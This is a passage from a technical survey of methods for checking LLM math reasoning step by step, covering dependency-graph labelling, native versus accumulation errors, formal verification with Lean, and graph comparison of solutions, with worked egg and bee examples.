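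*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* compared the dependency arrows that DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash drew for the same MATH solutions, which followed a fixed format with numbered steps. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.919 to 0.945 F1, so the choice of model makes little difference on such solutions, but the models could share the same mistakes. *HPFA* (2026), which merges several solutions to a problem into one graph, also reports agreement between models and warns that such agreement measures stability, not correctness.

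Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on long traces, because people labelled 31 of them from scratch. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the authors labelled the traces, with two working independently on each. Everyone used the same division of each trace into pieces, so the results do not reflect disagreements about where to divide it.

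Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Correcting for chance matters here because the arrow comparison covered 122,630 pairs of pieces and only a small share of them had an arrow, so two people who drew completely different arrows would still agree about most pairs. Alpha was high for both node types (0.89) and arrows, including their labels (0.92), although the annotators had helped to design the scheme and might agree more than outsiders would.

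Five language models then labelled the same pieces. Gemini 3 Flash was best on node types, with an F1 of 0.865, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on arrows, with 0.646. The other models scored between 0.425 and 0.583 on arrows. Lee and colleagues also measured agreement on arrows using alpha. It was 0.677 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human annotators, much lower than the 0.92 among the annotators, so ambiguity in the scheme cannot explain most of the model's errors.

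An arrow counts toward the 0.646 score only if its label is also right. A model that draws the correct arrow in the egg example but labels it "restate" instead of "infer" gets no credit for that arrow. The score for finding arrows regardless of label must be at least as high, but Lee and colleagues do not report it.

In other respects, 0.646 may be too high. A person had already divided the traces into pieces for the model, and Lee and colleagues chose the model because it scored best on these same traces. The traces were also fairly short, averaging about 70 pieces, compared with nearly 200 in the automatically labelled set.

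In a separate check, one person reviewed the automatic labels for 30 traces, correcting node types and adding, removing or relabelling arrows. The original labels scored 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for arrows against the corrected version. These scores are higher partly because someone who edits existing labels tends to keep any that seem reasonable. A reviewer who sees piece 6 marked as Reasoning may leave it alone, even if they would have chosen Restatement themselves. Missing arrows are also easy to overlook. The material differed too, as ten of the 30 traces were about debating topics. Lee and colleagues expect that labelling from scratch would have given lower scores.

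The 0.869 therefore measures how acceptable the labels are to a reader who has already seen them. The 0.646 is the more trustworthy estimate of accuracy, because the people who made the reference labels had not seen the model's labels. Newer models may do better, but the results for GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are only comparisons with other models.

Similar caution applies to PARC's high recall. Its reference premises came from o1-preview, and two authors checked a sample of 71. They disagreed with 4, usually because o1-preview had listed an unnecessary step. Since they reviewed existing labels, they too could have overlooked missing premises.

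The arrows in the full ReasoningFlow dataset also vary in quality. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for the arrows in 289 of the 1,260 traces because of technical failures, and its F1 for arrows was only 0.583. To check one consequence of missing arrows, they inspected 30 wrong steps that appeared to have no effect on an answer. Three of them appeared unused only because the graph lacked an arrow.

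## Checking each step and tracing an error to its source

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that models from 2024 struggled to find the first wrong step in a solution even when they could compare it with a reference solution.

### Finding the first wrong step

Srivatsa and colleagues asked six models to name the first wrong step in 1,002 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to MATH problems. Each model tried this with the wrong solution alone, with the reference solution added, and with a corrected version of the wrong solution instead of the reference. The table gives the percentage of solutions for which four of the models picked the right step:

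| Model | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, reference | GSM8K, corrected | MATH, alone | MATH, reference | MATH, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Random guessing would score 18.3% on the GSM8K problems and 9.5% on the MATH problems, whose solutions are longer.

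One of the problems shows why a reference solution helps so little. A space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the problem is to find the total number of kitchens. The reference solution computes 72/3 = 24, 24 − 12 − 7 = 5, and 3 × 5 = 15. The wrong solution uses x for the number of kitchens per cylinder, solves 3(19 + x) = 72 to get x = 5, and gives 5 as the answer. Its algebra is correct, but 5 is the number of kitchens in one cylinder, not in the whole station. Because the two solutions have almost no lines in common, comparing them line by line doesn't reveal this mistake.

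The corrected version avoids the mismatch. The model receives the reference and rewrites the wrong solution with as few changes as possible, keeping its method. This helped most models. But Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model fine-tuned to solve problems, often left the first error in place and added false steps later to reach the reference answer. Across all models, solving a problem correctly was only weakly associated with finding the error in a wrong solution to it.

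Newer models do better, though they still often pick the wrong step. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect proofs by GPT-4o and had experts mark the first error in each incorrect one. GPT-5.4 correctly accepted the proof or identified its first error for 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style proofs and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.7% and 64.5% on the two sets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.9% and 70.0%. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the proof was correct for 88.3% of the olympiad-style proofs, but this includes the 16% that it correctly rejected while picking the wrong step.

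*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with GPT-5 finding the first error in only 4.8% of wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. That is far below the rate for random guessing in Srivatsa and colleagues' study, so it probably reflects the test's set-up more than the model's ability.

### Native errors and accumulation errors

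PARC changes the task in two ways. The model checks each step against its premises alone, without the rest of the solution, and the procedure separates a step's own mistakes from the ones it inherits. A native error is a step that is wrong in itself, through bad arithmetic or an invalid inference. An accumulation error is a step that follows correctly from its premises, at least one of which is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues label the steps as follows:

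1. A model finds the premises of each step.
2. The model looks at each step in isolation and decides whether it contains a calculation mistake.
3. The model looks at the step and its premises and decides whether the step is consistent with them.
4. Any step that fails either check is a native error.
5. A program goes through the remaining steps in order. If a step has a wrong premise, it is an accumulation error. Otherwise it is correct.

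For the last stage to work, a premise must count as wrong whether its error was made in that step or carried over from an earlier one. Otherwise the label would reach only steps one arrow away from the original error.

Suppose a solution to the egg problem goes 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16:

| Step | Premises | Result of the checks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 | 16 laid, 3 eaten, 4 baked | Fails, because the result should be 9 | Native error |
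| 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 eggs left, $2 an egg | Passes, but the 8 is wrong | Accumulation error |

The second step passes only if the model takes the 8 as given. A model that sees the whole solution may work out that 9 eggs are left and mark the multiplication wrong too, so one error looks like two. Restricting the model to the premises makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the second step needs the price from the question and PARC gives the model the whole question, including the egg counts.

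### When several errors meet

To find the source of a wrong answer, a program can follow the arrows backward from it through the wrong steps until it reaches a native error. In the egg solution, this leads from the $16 to the 8. Several native errors can contribute to the same answer, but PARC's algorithm stops checking a step's premises as soon as it finds a wrong one, which is enough to label the step but can miss other sources.

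The definitions suggest a fuller rule: the sources of a wrong step are all the native errors among the step itself and its ancestors. Let P(k) be the premises of step k, and let N(k) be {k} if step k is a native error and empty otherwise. The set of sources is then

S(k) = N(k) ∪ (the union of S(j) over all j in P(k)).

A program can work this out in one pass from the first step to the last.

For example, suppose that a solution gets 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, misreads the price as $3 and ends with 8 × 3 = 24. Both the 8 and the $3 are sources of the 24. Correcting only the 8 gives $27, correcting only the price gives $16, and correcting both gives the correct answer, $18. In a benchmark where the task is to find the first error, such as ProcessBench, only the 8 would be accepted.

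Sometimes a step that introduces an error also depends on an earlier step that introduced one. In the solution 3 + 4 = 6, 16 − 6 = 11, 11 × 2 = 22, the 6 is wrong, and the 11 would be wrong even if the 6 were right, because 16 − 6 is 10. Both are native errors. The 6 should be corrected first, because that changes the second line's subtraction to 16 − 7, and the second line then needs to be checked again.

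Solutions to hard problems often contain many wrong steps. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for very hard problems. They marked 780 steps as incorrect, an average of nearly four per solution. The labels don't show how many of these steps only inherited an error from an earlier step. Errors tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after a few correct steps.

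People can follow the arrows themselves if software draws them. *When the Chain Breaks* describes an interface that marks wrong steps in red and highlights everything a chosen step depends on. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace of a digit-by-digit calculation. Starting from the answer, she followed the red path back to a step where the model should have reduced the thousands digit for a borrow but did not.

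### PARC's results by type of error

Mukherjee and colleagues compared PARC with a simpler method, in which the model sees all the text so far and chooses a label for each step. These are the percentages of steps that two models labelled correctly in wrong solutions to GSM8K problems:

| Model | What the model sees | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier text | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
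| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | All earlier text | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The biggest gain is on accumulation errors, but part of it comes from a change in how those errors are labelled. A model given all the earlier text has to find the earlier mistake and recognise that the current step inherits it, whereas with PARC the model only has to find the native error, and a program labels the steps that inherit it. The gain on native errors, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o (both 2024 models), is better evidence that a short context helps a model check a step.

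PARC can find an accumulation error only if the model caught a native error upstream. Llama missed about a quarter of the native errors, so steps whose only upstream errors were among those would have looked correct. Missing arrows seem to have mattered less, since Llama's average accuracy on GSM8K barely changed when it used the reference premises instead of its own (81.5% against 81.9%).

The gains came with more false alarms. In wrong solutions, Llama rejected about one correct step in nine, compared with one in 31 when it saw all the earlier text. In fully correct GSM8K solutions, its accuracy on steps fell from 98.6% to 94.7%. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept every step of a correct seven-step solution 68% of the time, down from 91%. On MATH, Llama's accuracy on fully correct solutions fell further, from 96.2% to 77.9%, while GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

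*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a checker's general tendency to reject steps "strictness". Some of PARC's improvement may come from greater strictness, because a stricter checker catches more errors even if it is no better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Strictness alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's results in the table, because its accuracy on accumulation errors rose by 32 points while its accuracy on correct steps fell by less than 2.

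### Why inserted errors are easier to find

When given only the premises of each step, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 86.2% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions where GPT-4o had inserted an error, and 74.5% in solutions that were already wrong. GPT-4o labelled 86.7% and 65.2% correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that tests with inserted errors can make models look better at finding errors than they are.

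They don't explain the difference, but there are likely reasons. GPT-4o was told to insert a mathematical or logical error, which is what the checks test for. It also started from a sound solution, so the error stands out in otherwise clear text. A model that goes wrong by itself may have misunderstood the problem, and then its steps can be consistent with each other without answering the question. It may also make several mistakes, or one so natural that the checking model would make it too.

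Consistent with this explanation, Srivatsa and colleagues found that models tended to name a step well after the real error when that error was a misunderstanding of the question. Their wrong guesses about calculation mistakes were not biased toward later steps.

### Checking paragraphs in order

Other checkers differ from PARC in how much context the model gets and how much of the checking a program can do. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the judging to a model. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the trace into a small programming language. Several other systems translate steps into Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

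| Method | What a program checks | What a model judges | What can go wrong before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARC | Nothing, though a program spreads the error labels | Premises, arithmetic and logic | The model misses a premise |
| Graph of Verification | Nothing, though a program sets the order | Every step or paragraph | A paragraph hides several steps |
| VeryTrace | Arithmetic, references to earlier steps and some constraints | Inferences in words, assumptions and the conclusion | The translator repairs or changes a step |
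| Lean | The proof of a formal statement | Whether the statement matches the step | The translator drops a premise or changes the claim |

Graph of Verification checks each node, which can be a single step or a block of several steps, after checking its premises. It accepts a node only if all its premises have passed and the model finds that the node follows from them. It stops at the first failure, so it doesn't separate native from accumulation errors.

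Fang and colleagues tested the checking of single steps on triangles of sums. Each triangle has a row of four-digit numbers at the top, and every number below is the sum of the two above it. With eight numbers at the top, the triangle takes 28 additions, and half of the triangles had one wrong digit. When Qwen2.5-72B checked a whole triangle at once, it scored an F1 of 49.5 (as ProcessBench defines it). Checking one addition at a time raised this to 98.1, while a calculator would have scored 100. The experiment shows how much a long text weakens a model's attention.

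On ordinary solutions, Fang and colleagues got better results by treating each paragraph as a block and showing the model all the paragraphs that had already passed. This version hardly uses the graph, because the model reads everything in its original order, but it still beat PARC. For Qwen2.5-32B, the F1 on ProcessBench's GSM8K problems was 59.8 when the model checked the whole solution at once, 70.0 with PARC and 78.1 with paragraphs in order. On the MATH problems, the scores were 49.4, 66.5 and 72.7. Fang and colleagues attribute PARC's lower scores to the difficulty of extracting premises from loosely written text.

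A model that checks steps in order may overlook an error and first reject a later step, where the consequences are obvious. PRO, the method Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, is meant to fix this. It also checks whether the next step follows from the current one. When something looks wrong, a model lists up to five steps that might be the source and rewrites each in turn. If a rewritten step fits the text before and after it, this counts as evidence that the original step was the source. A model then weighs all the evidence and picks one step.

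Wang, Yang and colleagues ran these methods on ProcessBench's 400 GSM8K solutions, taking the figures for the whole solution at once from the benchmark's leaderboard. For two of the models, the percentages of correct solutions accepted and of first errors found were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B, correct accepted | Qwen2.5-32B, errors found | DeepSeek-V3.2, correct accepted | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors found |
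|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 98.5 | 45.9 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| PARC | 83.9 | 58.0 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| Graph of Verification | 94.8 | 68.1 | 95.3 | 79.7 |
| PRO | 94.3 | 68.1 | 95.3 | 80.7 |

Dividing the solution helped Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, find errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, found just as many without division, but dividing the solution reduced its false alarms. PARC was slightly worse than checking the whole solution at finding DeepSeek's errors, so its advantage from 2024 may not carry over to stronger models, at least on easy problems. With DeepSeek, PRO beat Graph of Verification by only about two solutions.

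PARC's results also depend heavily on who runs it. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-72B, it accepted only 75.1% of correct GSM8K solutions. Fang and colleagues, citing a public reply by PARC's authors, give 97.8% for the same model and problems. Prompts can evidently affect the results as much as the method does.

Used alone, PRO's rewriting test would count against the true source of the error in the egg problem. Changing the 8 to a 9 corrects the first step, but the next step still multiplies 8 by 2, so the two steps no longer agree. A fairer test would correct a step and then redo everything that depends on it. For simple arithmetic, running Hegde's straight-line program does this. It returns 9 and then $18, which confirms that the mistake in the first step accounts for the whole error.

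### Turning a trace into something a program can run

In VeryTrace, every step of the translated trace has a type. A COMPUTE step contains an expression and the value that the trace gives for it. An ASSUME step brings in a premise from the problem, a DEDUCE step draws an inference in words, and a CONCLUDE step states the answer. Each step also lists its premises. The egg slip might become:

- COMPUTE eggs_left = 16 − 3 − 4, stated value 8
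- COMPUTE money = eggs_left × 2, stated value 16

A program evaluates the first expression, gets 9 and reports a mismatch. It evaluates the second using the trace's value of 8, so that line passes and the program reports only the first error. The program also checks that each premise comes from an earlier step, and it tests any constraint that the translator could write as a formula, such as "the number of eggs is at least 0". A model judges whether inferences in words are valid, whether assumptions fit the problem, and whether the conclusion follows.

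The share of checks the program can handle depends on the subject. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, it handled 80.7% of the calculation checks but only 10.8% of the constraint checks. On stories about family relationships, it handled less than 3% of each type.

The translator is also a language model, so it may correct errors in the trace as it translates. If it writes 9 where the trace mistakenly has 8, the program won't detect the error. Zhong and colleagues worried especially that a translator might leave out a condition that the trace violates. They therefore have one model extract the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the trace, and another translate the trace afterwards. But they instruct the second model to add any further assumptions that the trace makes, so an unjustified assumption can get into the list, and a model must then identify it as unjustified.

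The evidence for each part of the design is limited. Zhong and colleagues had Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking revise its solution whenever VeryTrace found a fault, which raised its AIME score from 25 problems to 27. The score stayed at 25 when a model did the program's checks. With the two translation stages merged into one, Qwen3 solved one problem fewer than with the full design. When used only to accept or reject solutions to ProcessBench's GSM8K problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. That rejection rate is higher than those for Graph of Verification in the table above, although VeryTrace used a different model.

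### Translating steps into Lean

Lean can check much more than arithmetic, including algebra, inequalities and logical arguments. *Safe* (2025) translates one step at a time into Lean. If a step transforms an inequality, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one becomes the statement to prove. The translating model may also mark a step as needing no check or as beyond what Lean can handle. For the other steps, another model or a search program looks for a proof, and Lean checks any proof it finds.

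When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, and this check doesn't rely on a model's judgment. Failing to find a proof is much weaker evidence that the statement is false, since it may be true but hard to prove. FaithSieve therefore also tries to prove the negation of a suspicious claim or to find a counterexample. It marks a claim as passed, refuted or inconclusive.

Translation is again the weak point. Some mistakes are technical. In Lean, for example, 7 / 2 equals 3 if the translator has declared the numbers as natural numbers, because division then rounds down. Other mistakes change the meaning, as when the translator drops a premise, reverses an implication, or replaces a doubtful claim with a similar one that is true. *HERMES* (2025) guards against such mistakes by translating the Lean statement back into ordinary language and having a model compare the result with the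 original step.

FaithSieve gives each translation a score,

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol,

where S_prem measures how well the premises survived, S_conc does the same for the conclusion, and S_hol covers broader faults such as a reversed implication. A model assigns all three, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a translation of 8 × 2 = 16 kept the number of eggs but lost the price, S_prem would be 0.5, and S would be at most 0.71. If a translation scores too low, a model revises it. If it still fails, its Lean result counts as inconclusive.

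Checking a faithful statement can still miss an error. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a strong prover may prove c directly from a without checking the faulty step to b. For example, a solution that finds x = −5 instead of 5 and then correctly states |x| = 5 would pass. FaithSieve tries to prevent this by splitting each step into small transitions, each with its own premises and goal.

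Accumulation errors can also lead a formal checker to accept a false conclusion, because anything follows from contradictory premises. Suppose the premises for the last egg step include both "eggs left = 16 − 3 − 4" and the trace's claim "eggs left = 8". They can't both be true, so Lean could prove that Janet earns $16, $18 or $1,000. To check the multiplication on its own, the translator has to supply the 8 and the price and leave out the subtraction. This is a strong reason to work out each step's premises before using a formal checker.

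With these precautions, Lean did help. FaithSieve raised GPT-5.4's exact score from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad proofs and from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university ones. On the olympiad proofs, splitting the steps and arranging them in a graph raised the score to 75.7% without Lean. When Wang, Wu and colleagues loosened the requirement for faithful translations, the score fell to 70.9%, so GPT-5.4 did worse with unreliable Lean evidence than with none. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, most of the gain came from reviewing small transitions in ordinary language, which raised the score from 53.7% to 71.1%. The full system reached 74.0%.

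Having a model write its whole solution in Lean is not a reliable alternative. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested this on logic problems. Very few of the proofs compiled. Those that did usually consisted of one general command telling Lean to simplify the statement, so they bore little relation to the written steps.

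### Premises that nobody wrote down

A formal checker accepts a step only if it follows from the premises supplied, but ordinary solutions leave out facts any reader knows. The solution to Weng's babysitting problem, for example, divides by 60 without mentioning that an hour has 60 minutes. Unless the translator adds this fact, the checker will reject a correct step. But a translator that is free to add facts can also add a false one that makes the checker accept an incorrect step.

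*When the Chain Breaks* describes a strict checker that flags any small leap or unstated assumption. The system finds premises with PARC's method, has a model translate each step into formulas, and passes them to Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. It also looks up factual claims on the web. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the system had a recall of 0.801 and a precision of 0.306 with GPT-5. Asking GPT-5 directly whether each sentence was wrong gave a recall of 0.658 and a precision of 0.432.

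The designers chose high recall because they expected people to review the flags. A precision of 0.306 is a serious problem for tracing errors automatically, because about seven in ten flags are false, and each false flag also makes every step that depends on the flagged step look like an accumulation error.

*VeriCoT*, a checker for subjects outside mathematics and programming, lists the premises a reader must accept for the reasoning to hold. Such a list would also be useful in mathematics, where some unstated premises are harmless and others are the error. A solution that divides both sides of an equation by x assumes that x is not zero, just as Weng's assumes that an hour has 60 minutes. A strict checker would flag both steps in the same way, but a reader who saw both premises written out would know to question the one about x.

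## Comparing a solution's graph with graphs of other solutions

Checking each step is a poor way to find a missing step. Suppose a solution to the egg problem says that Janet has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left and therefore makes $9. A checker may notice that the last step doesn't follow. Comparing the solution's graph with a correct one also shows why, because the correct graph has a node for the $2 price that matches nothing in the wrong solution.

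Comparison can also reveal a step that uses the wrong number. *Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that involves placing a quarter of 1,000 items and then a third of the rest. The model correctly calculated 1000/4 = 250, but it skipped 1000 − 250 = 750 and took a third of 250. In the reference graph, 750 is a premise of the last step, so the comparison identifies both the missing node and the step that depends on it.

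### Matching a trace against reference graphs

Zhang and colleagues call their method DATG, short for Directed Acyclic Trace Graph. It has four stages:

1. The model Qwen3.6-Plus writes five solutions to the problem in English.
2. GPT-5.4 converts each solution into a graph. Every node has an identifier, a formula (the "anchor"), a short description and a list of premises.
3. GPT-5.4 then acts as the aligner. It looks for each anchor in the trace under test and quotes the passage that supports the match. It can't add nodes of its own.
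4. A program scores the trace against all five graphs and keeps the best match.

Because the anchors are formulas, they can match a trace in any language. Each anchor gets one of four labels. For the anchor r = 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, they work like this:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| COMMIT | The trace correctly establishes the anchor | It derives r = 9 |
| ATTEMPT | The trace gets only part of the way | It writes only r = 16 − 3 |
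| ERROR | The trace reaches an incompatible result | It computes r = 11 |
| MISSING | The trace has no relevant passage | It never considers how many eggs are left |

The program calculates three scores from the labels. Let V be the set of nodes in the reference graph and E the set of arrows.

- **Committed Anchor Recall:** CAR = (number of nodes in V labelled COMMIT) / |V|
- **Path Monotonic Fidelity:** PMF = |M| / |E|, where M contains the arrows whose two ends are both labelled COMMIT, with the premise appearing no later than the step that needs it, or in the same block of text
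- **Harmful Action Rate:** HAR = |A_harm| / max(1, |A_judge|), where A_judge contains the mathematical actions in the trace that bear on the reference graph, and A_harm contains the harmful ones

An action is harmful if it contradicts something established, uses the wrong premise, miscalculates, repeats itself needlessly or makes no mathematical sense. Mistakes that the trace corrects don't count as harmful. The best match is the graph with the highest CAR, with ties going to the higher PMF and then the lower HAR.

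PMF measures dependency fidelity only loosely. It checks that a premise appears in time, not that the later step uses it.

Here are the labels for the solution that ends with $9, using the six-node egg graph as the only reference:

| Reference node | In the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 16 eggs laid | 16 | COMMIT |
| 3 eaten | 3 | COMMIT |
| 4 baked | 4 | COMMIT |
| 9 eggs left | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | COMMIT |
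| $2 an egg | – | MISSING |
| $18 earned | $9 | ERROR |

Four of the six nodes are labelled COMMIT, so CAR = 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Three of the graph's five arrows lead to the 9 and two lead to the $18. Only those leading to the 9 count towards PMF, so PMF = 3/5 = 0.6. If the aligner treats the trace's two conclusions as the actions to judge, one of them is harmful and HAR = 1/2. If it also counts the three facts from the question as actions, HAR falls to 1/5. HAR therefore depends on how finely the aligner divides the trace. The prompt also limits the aligner to five harmful actions per trace, so HAR can be too low when a trace has many mistakes.

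### Changing only the language of the trace

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why reasoning models do worse in some languages. One common explanation is that the models misread the question. To separate reading from reasoning, they kept the questions in English and changed only the language of the trace, by starting it with a sentence such as "I will start thinking in Swahili". They tested three Qwen3 models in 12 languages on PolyMath, a multilingual collection with 125 problems per difficulty level. These are some results for the 4-billion-parameter model on problems of medium difficulty:

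| Language of the trace | Accuracy (%) | CAR | PMF | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.6 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| French | 43.2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Bengali | 16.0 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Telugu | 4.0 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The question was in English throughout, so misreading it can't explain a drop this large. The same model averaged 29.2% when the questions were in Swahili or Telugu and the traces in English, compared with 2.0% when the questions were in English and the traces in Swahili or Telugu.

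The graph scores also measure how far the wrong traces got before failing, which accuracy doesn't. Wrong traces in English established 64% of the reference nodes on average, while wrong traces in Swahili established 12%.

HAR is less informative in English, where it averaged 0.03 for correct traces and 0.04 for wrong ones. The wrong traces may have failed mainly by leaving steps out or reaching the token limit, or the aligner may have missed their mistakes.

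Zhang and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the Swahili and Telugu traces. Loop-Retry inspects a trace after a quarter of its token limit. If the latest text is repetitive and contains no new mathematics, the program discards the trace and has the model start again, for up to five attempts. Formula-Retry first has the model write a plan in English and symbols, with lines such as "16 − 3 − 4 = ?", and then continue in the target language. It also restarts after a loop. These are the results from new runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on the medium problems:

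| Method | Swahili accuracy (%) | Telugu accuracy (%) | CAR | PMF | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 4.8 | 8.0 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Loop-Retry | 35.2 | 8.8 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Formula-Retry | 18.4 | 9.6 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The improvement is convincing only for Swahili. In Telugu, a stronger penalty on repeated words reached 12.8% without any retries. Formula-Retry also avoids part of the problem by having the model plan in English. It worked best on easy problems, where it raised average accuracy from 55.2% to 81.2%. Neither method uses the graphs, so the results are only indirect evidence that the graphs identified the right faults.

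### Valid routes that no reference took

A correct solution can score badly if it takes a different route. Suppose a solution works out what all the eggs would sell for and subtracts the value of the eggs Janet uses: 16 × 2 = 32, 3 × 2 = 6, 4 × 2 = 8, and 32 − 6 − 8 = 18. It has every node in the same six-node graph except the 9, so its CAR is 5/6. But four of the graph's five arrows begin or end at the 9, so its PMF is only 1/5, compared with 3/5 for the wrong solution that ends with $9.

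The five references are meant to reduce this risk, and the aligner is instructed to leave a node unmatched rather than force a match, but an unmatched node still lowers CAR and PMF. To see how much the references varied, Zhang and colleagues compared each one with the other four. The best matches averaged a CAR of 0.98 and a PMF of 0.92, or 0.95 and 0.84 on hard problems. The references are therefore quite similar, which is unsurprising because one model wrote them all, and they do little to reduce the risk for a trace that takes a different approach.

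Correct traces in languages other than English averaged a CAR of 0.79 and a PMF of 0.67 on the hard problems. A trace can therefore miss a third of the arrows and still reach the right answer, though some of these traces may have skipped steps rather than solved the problem a different way.

The references may also favour models related to the one that wrote them. On medium problems in English, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had similar accuracy (53.6% and 50.4%), but Qwen3-4B had a higher CAR (0.78 against 0.55) and a lower HAR (0.04 against 0.31). The DeepSeek model's traces may have been messier, but a different style of solution would also change the scores in this way.

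Another risk is that GPT-5.4 both builds the graphs and aligns the traces, so misreading a problem can affect both stages. Two people audited 240 traces in French, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. They judged 97.5% of the reference nodes and 96.5% of the arrows valid, and the automatic CAR and PMF scores differed from the audited ones by about 0.05 on average. PMF was off by 0.118 in French but only 0.014 in Swahili. Most Swahili scores were close to zero, which left little room for error, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 reads Swahili better.

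The auditors confirmed 90.1% of the harmful actions that GPT-5.4 reported, but only 65.4% in French. They didn't measure how many it missed. These figures support Zhang and colleagues' advice to use DATG for comparing groups of traces, not for verifying proofs.

### Comparing several attempts at one problem

A new problem may have no reference solution. A common alternative is self-consistency, which has a model solve the problem several times and takes the most frequent answer. This vote uses only the final answers, so it can't show where the attempts diverged.

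*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares the steps. In its method, DDRG, a model writes three solutions and turns each into a graph whose nodes are exact quotations. The model then looks for conflicting claims about the same quantity. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, works out the disputed fact without access to the final answers or the vote. If it rejects a claim that the winning answer depends on, the program removes that claim and everything derived from it, and the first model writes a new solution. Otherwise, DDRG keeps the winning answer.

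In one GSM8K problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and 60 more leave, and the question is how many return if all the bees still outside come back. The three solutions gave 90, 15 and 75, and the tie-break chose 90 because it came first. That solution added 30 and 60 correctly but ignored the 15 bees that had already returned. Another solution had (30 − 15) + 60 = 75. The larger model used this conflict to find the omission, and the new solution gave the correct answer, 75.

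Such corrections were rare. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 91.89% to 92.27% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.64% to 88.48% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across five benchmarks, most of them not mathematical, the method corrected 63 of Qwen's wrong answers and made 29 correct ones wrong.

It is also unclear whether the graphs helped. On a subset of 160 questions, the full method got 118 right, a version without graphs got 117, and the vote alone got 116. Much of the benefit may come from having a larger model check the disputed claims. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that combining a weaker model's vote with a stronger model's answers was not reliably better than using the stronger model alone.

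### Building a consensus graph

Another approach is to merge the graphs and keep what the attempts have in common. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, do this with five solutions in a method called CRAFT. A program first removes steps whose vocabulary is unusual for the group. A language model then turns each solution into a graph, and the program merges the graphs. Within one solution S, an arrow e from step u to step v has the weight

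W_S(e) = 0.7 × conf(e) + 0.3 × J(u, v),

where conf(e) is the language model's confidence in the arrow and J(u, v) is the overlap between the words of the two steps. The program adds up the weights from all the solutions that contain the arrow, divides by five, and deletes the arrow if the result is below 0.3. Finally, a model writes a new solution by following the remaining graph from premises to conclusion.

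With these settings, CRAFT deletes any arrow found in only one of the five solutions, because its weight is at most 1/5 = 0.2 if confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose only one of five solutions to the bee problem subtracts the 15 bees that returned. CRAFT would delete the arrows unique to that solution, even though it is the correct one. A false step with ordinary vocabulary, such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, could also easily pass the word filter.

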